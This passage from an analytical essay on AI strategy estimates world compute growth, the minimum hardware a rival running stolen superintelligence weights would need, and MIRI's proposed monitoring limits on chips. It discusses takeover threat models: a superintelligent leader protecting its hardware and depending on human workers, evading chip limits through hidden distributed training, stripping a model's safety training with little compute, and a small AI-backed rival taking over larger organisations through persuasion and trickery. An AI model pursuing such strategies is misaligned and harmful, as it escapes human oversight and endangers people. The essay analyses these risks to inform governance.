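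new share = 1 − g^(−t)

The table gives the result for that growth rate and two slower ones. Dean projected 2.25-fold growth, and Europe 2031 forecasts that growth will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031, measured by electrical power.

| Yearly growth | New after 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 26% | 45% | 70% | 91% |
| 2.25-fold | 18% | 33% | 56% | 80% |
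| 1.25-fold | 5% | 11% | 20% | 36% |

The share of the world's compute that is new at the end of the coming year may be a little below 70%. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that holds for the whole of 2026, the world's total will grow about 2.7-fold this year, and a little over 60% of the year-end total will be new.

If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a leader that starts with 10% of it and buys nothing would have only 3% a year later. A follower that started with 1% and got a tenth of all new chips would overtake it after about six and a half months. But the leader would be buying too, and the biggest labs have already reserved a lot of future chip output. A follower needs a place in the queue as well as money, and its government may need to let the chips through.

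Slower growth in the chip supply would protect a leader's position. If superintelligence arrived in 2031 and the supply was growing only 25% a year, 80% of the compute available a year later would already belong to someone. Rivals would then have to rent, pool or seize existing chips, unless the new AI greatly sped up chip production.

A follower can also gain ground without increasing its share of the world's chips. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, China keeps a roughly constant 12% to 13% of the world's compute but pools it in one national project. The share of China's compute used to develop advanced AI rises to 90%, from a starting point Dean gives as 20% in one place and 40% in another. By the end of 2027, the project has about 12% of the world's compute and the leading American company has 20%. If China had the same model as the leader and 60% of its compute, it would do research about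 77% as fast, assuming research speed scales with the square root of compute.

The pooling is plausible, but the constant share now looks too high for China. It fits the end of 2025 counting smuggled and rented chips, but the American rule of November 2026 threatens access to the rented ones. If China keeps all its chips, including the rented ones, and has 4.8 million H100e at the end of 2026, then adds two million in 2027, it would have about 7% of the 100 million that Dean expects worldwide. A project with 90% of China's compute would have less than a third of the leader's, and its research would be about 55% as fast. If the two started at the same point, the project would be more than five months behind after a year, compared with less than three in Dean's version.

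Europe 2031 forecasts a larger share of compute for China, rising from 11% to about 15% by 2031. But it measures compute by electrical power, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

Even with a falling share of the world's compute, China could gain a lot from pooling. If its best-equipped lab has 20% of the country's compute, a national project with 90% would have 4.5 times as much. China could start pooling with the chips it already has.

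## How little hardware would a dangerous rival need?

Suppose a follower tries all of this and still has only a tiny fraction of the leader's hardware. The last premise of the hardware argument is that such a follower is too weak to matter to the leader, but "too weak" can mean two things. A follower is *relatively* weak if it runs far fewer copies than the leader, and *absolutely* weak if it has too few chips to do serious harm or to keep improving its AI. A leader can make its rivals relatively weak just by adding chips of its own, but to make them absolutely weak, it has to take away their chips or keep them from getting the model.

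The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just from their share of the total. If a leader had controlled 99.9% of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, everyone else would still have had 20,000, more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

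### The smallest machine that can run the model

Dean's two-trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte at four bits per parameter. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. That fits the model and leaves 128 gigabytes for the KV caches, which hold each copy's working memory.

Dean's allowance of 25 gigabytes per copy, for 20,000 tokens of text, would leave room for five copies, but it was for a model five times larger. If the smaller model has proportionally fewer and narrower layers, each copy's cache needs about 8.5 gigabytes and the server can hold 15 copies. A copy handling 200,000 tokens would use most of the spare memory by itself.

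The eight chips can together read about 38 terabytes a second, so each copy could write at most 34 tokens a second, and fewer after allowing for the time the chips take to exchange results. That is about three times the speed of human thought, which Dean puts at roughly ten words a second. The whole server would do as much thinking as 17 to 50 people who never slept. In Dean's forecast, the leader's AI researchers write at least 500,000 times as much text as this server could.

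A machine with eight H200s and its share of the supporting equipment would draw about 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so eight H200s might cost $250,000 or somewhat more. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, noted that a single training run could turn a capability nobody has into one that anyone with the weights can use on a large scale.

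The minimum hardware depends on the model. Dean's earlier ten-trillion-parameter model would need five of these servers. A follower could use fewer AI chips by keeping the weights in ordinary computer memory, but then generating each token might take seconds.

If the 20,000 H100e in the example above were all H200s, they would make up 2,500 servers and run between 12,500 and 37,500 copies. That is a tiny fraction of the leader's total, but more than the number of employees at most companies and many government agencies.

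### Running a model is easier than improving it

A follower with one server could use a stolen model but could hardly train a new one. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² training calculations. At that rate, they would need almost six years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A follower with eight chips would need twice as long.

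Modifying an existing model takes much less hardware than training a new one. Further training with 10²³ calculations would take 16 H100s about ten weeks, and that much training might be enough to remove a model's safety training or make it better at one kind of work. So a follower with very little hardware might be able to adapt a superintelligence it had stolen, but not build the next one.

A follower with 20,000 H100e could do real research. It would have a thousandth of the leader's compute in the example, so if research speed grows with the square root of compute (an elasticity of 0.5), it would need about 32 years to do what the leader does in one. With an elasticity of 0.8, it would need about 250 years. But its researchers would be copies of a superintelligence, and they might still improve their AI faster than any human lab did in 2024. The follower would become more dangerous every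 year, even with no realistic chance of catching up.

### How the floor could fall

As algorithms improve, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After three years at that rate, the 16 H100s could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 in about 11 weeks instead of six years. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

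The cost of running models has fallen even faster. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls at a median rate of 73-fold a year. The rate varies a lot with the score chosen, and a different average that leaves out one extreme case gives 27-fold. These figures include the effects of cheaper chips and lower prices, so they don't mean that the memory a model needs shrinks as fast.

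Memory determines how small a single server can be. If the leader shrank Dean's two-trillion-parameter model another fivefold, the weights would take up 200 gigabytes and fit on two H200s.

There must be a limit to how little hardware a rival could use. Ruiloba Portilla cites research in which models below a certain size never learned rare and complex tasks, however much data they saw, because common tasks used up their capacity. Davidson and Houlden say their very large estimates of possible software progress describe how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute. They think there could be much less room to cut compute while keeping ability the same.

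A superintelligent leader might get close to those limits quickly. The more efficient its algorithms became, the more harm a leak could do, because others could do more with every chip outside the leader's control. The leader would keep its relative lead but might still prefer that nobody else had the algorithms.

In the extreme case, which Byrnes calls a "brain in a box in a basement" in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. If that is possible, the leader can infer almost nothing about how dangerous a follower is from the size of its chip stock.

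### What the human brain suggests

The human brain shows that a fairly small physical system can support human-level intelligence. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) and concluded that 10¹⁵ calculations a second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. One H100 can do about that many at 16-bit precision.

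The estimate relies mainly on counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each carries a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 calculations to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

Other methods give very different answers. Scaling up from computer models of the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on how much detail of the retina's function the model is meant to capture. Scaling up from image-recognition programs gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

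Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for a lower figure. Byrnes thinks that imitating individual brain cells wastes computation, much as a laptop would if it multiplied two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator instead of multiplying them directly. For an AI that uses the brain's methods directly, Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ calculations a second a very conservative upper limit. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent a few years improving the algorithms.

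The table converts these estimates into H100s at 16-bit precision. It includes a median forecast from the website Metaculus that Byrnes cites and disputes.

| Estimate for human-level AI | Calculations per second | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of the main range | 10¹³ | 0.01 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Carlsmith, high end of the main range | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
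| Metaculus, five years after the first such AI | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 1,000,000 |

Memory may be a tighter constraint than calculation speed. One copy of Dean's two-trillion-parameter model, writing 34 tokens a second, does about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, well below Carlsmith's central figure, but it needs eight chips because of the amount of memory it requires.

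Estimates of the brain's memory are even less settled. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader pointed out that some people have memorised thousands of books. Even 100 gigabytes would fit on one H200, though not on the gaming card in Byrnes's example. Byrnes kept the 75% anyway. If each synapse had to be counted separately, the total would be about 10 to 100 terabytes, which would take 9 to 89 servers to hold. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, argued that compressing the brain's memory so heavily would require much more computation, and that training such an AI would take about 1,000 chips.

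Carlsmith stresses that creating the software for such a system could be extremely hard even if the computers to run it already exist. The human brain also can't be used to determine the minimum hardware needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by looking at one existing bridge, which may show that a certain number is enough but not how few would do. The brain is evidence about human-level intelligence, so it is little help in estimating how much hardware a superintelligence needs.

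Davidson and Houlden make a similar estimate for training. They multiply Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ calculations a second by thirty years of life, which gives about 10²⁴ calculations for everything a person learns. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, 16 H100s could train it in about two years. Nobody knows how to make an AI learn this efficiently today, but a superintelligent leader might find out.

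### MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to stop dangerous AI development. The agreement would require any set of chips with more than 16 H100e to be in a monitored facility. It would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement compares its limit of 16 H100e to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. MIRI chose the limit partly to leave households alone, so it is closer to a judgement about how much hardware the world could leave unmonitored for now, with 2025 algorithms, than an estimate of the smallest dangerous stock. Scher and colleagues say the limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate. After three years it would be less than one H100,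 and ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

Someone could evade the limit on calculating speed by hiding thousands of small groups of chips, each below the limit, and training a model across them over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes simulations of this and adds a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the second limit nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites, each of which would have to be installed and maintained in secret.

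The server with eight H200s would be legal under both limits. It has 8 H100e and 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so its owner could run a model stolen from the leader without telling anyone. The agreement allows this because it is meant to prevent anyone from training such a model. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also need controls on inference, which would be more invasive.

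Once a superintelligence exists and its weights have leaked, even MIRI's strict limits would be too loose. A leader that wanted to stop every rival from running the model would have to look for individual servers.

### Would the leader's numbers decide the outcome?

A follower with a few servers could be dangerous and still lose badly. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most kinds of work, the amount of inference a side can run would matter to its economy in roughly the way the size of its workforce does today. The leader could use its extra copies of the AI to design better technology and run more factories, then use what they produced to get further ahead. A follower with ten copies would have to choose a few problems to work on.

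Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, argued in 2019 that a fairly short lead might be enough for a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to take over the world. Kokotajlo suggested that a country with a thirty-year technological lead during or after the Industrial Revolution could probably have conquered everyone else. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might be enough.

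Paul Christiano replied that a company that kept its inventions to itself would struggle to stay ahead. It would have to buy chips and other supplies from the rest of the economy, and competitors that sold their technology would have more money to spend on those supplies. He agreed, however, that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

Kokotajlo later described a different mistake in the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). A leader can collect more and more secret ideas without increasing its lead in time, just as two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get farther apart as they speed up but stay three seconds apart. If most new ideas are public, they help the leader and its rival equally, and the lead in time shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up tenfold is then almost as hard as stretching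 it to thirty years at the old speed.

Both objections are weaker when the leader has most of the hardware. It doesn't need to outbid the rest of the economy for chips it already controls, and it probably makes most new discoveries itself and can keep them secret. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start would probably get a decisive advantage. So a large hardware lead makes the leader much more likely to win an open contest.

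However, the advantage grows more slowly than the number of copies because copies duplicate one another's work. Under Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, a thousand times as many AI researchers would speed up software progress only about eightfold if the compute for experiments stayed the same. Even in work that needs no experiments, they would achieve only about 63 times as much. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the size of this duplication effect, and it hardly applies to jobs that are easy to divide into separate parts.

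The gains from longer thinking also level off. If a small rival has the leader's weights and enough chips to reach that point, the leader can't get a better answer from the same model by letting it think longer. But Ruiloba Portilla finds that newer models can usually use more tokens before they level off, so extra chips might keep improving a superintelligence's answers past the point where they stop helping current models.

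A rival with a weaker model would be worse off because it would have to generate more tokens to get the same results, which is hardest for a lab short of chips. On one science test, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to get the same score, and Ruiloba Portilla's overall estimate is 25 times as many.

A small rival might also gain hardware by taking over a larger organisation. Kokotajlo points out that small organisations often gain control of large ones, and imagines a company taking over a government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, with the help of AI. A rival with a persuasive superintelligence on one server could try something similar with a company or state that owns thousands of servers.

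### When attack is cheaper than defence

A rival could be dangerous without overtaking the leader. Scher and colleagues expect that advanced AI will make some kinds of attack cheap and very hard to defend against, possibly including attacks with biological weapons. They add that even where defence eventually wins, there may be a dangerous period first. For example, it may be possible to secure all important computer systems, but AIs could learn to attack them before that work is finished.

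Byrnes argues that big, responsible organisations might fail to protect everyone from careless individuals' AIs, even if the organisations always have more powerful AIs. The organisations may fail to cooperate, defence may be harder than attack, or they may not even try. Governments and companies already have far more resources than any small laboratory, yet they have not managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Whether an AI can cause a catastrophe therefore depends more on what it can do than on whether other AIs are more powerful.

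This argument works well for danger to people but less well for danger to a superintelligent leader. A single AI with one set of goals wouldn't have the same trouble cooperating, and it would have strong reason to protect its own hardware. Many things that could kill people would not harm a computer. Of Byrnes's three reasons, only the difficulty of defence clearly applies to the leader.

The leader might still be vulnerable to attacks on people, since at first it would probably need them to run power stations, repair equipment and make chips. How long it needed them would depend partly on how much hardware it takes to replace a worker. Byrnes notes that if controlling each robot in real time took 10,000 high-end chips, an AI could not rebuild an industrial economy from a few surviving machines, but it might if one chip were enough.

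The leader's hardware would also be easier to find than its rival's. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather AI chips in a few places because the chips would then be easier to watch and disable. The leader's largest data centres are already in a few places, and they draw so much power that they are visible from space. A rival with one server could hide it in an ordinary building. The leader could spread its chips out or guard them well, but spreading them out would slow some of its work, and guarding them would take time it might not have at first.
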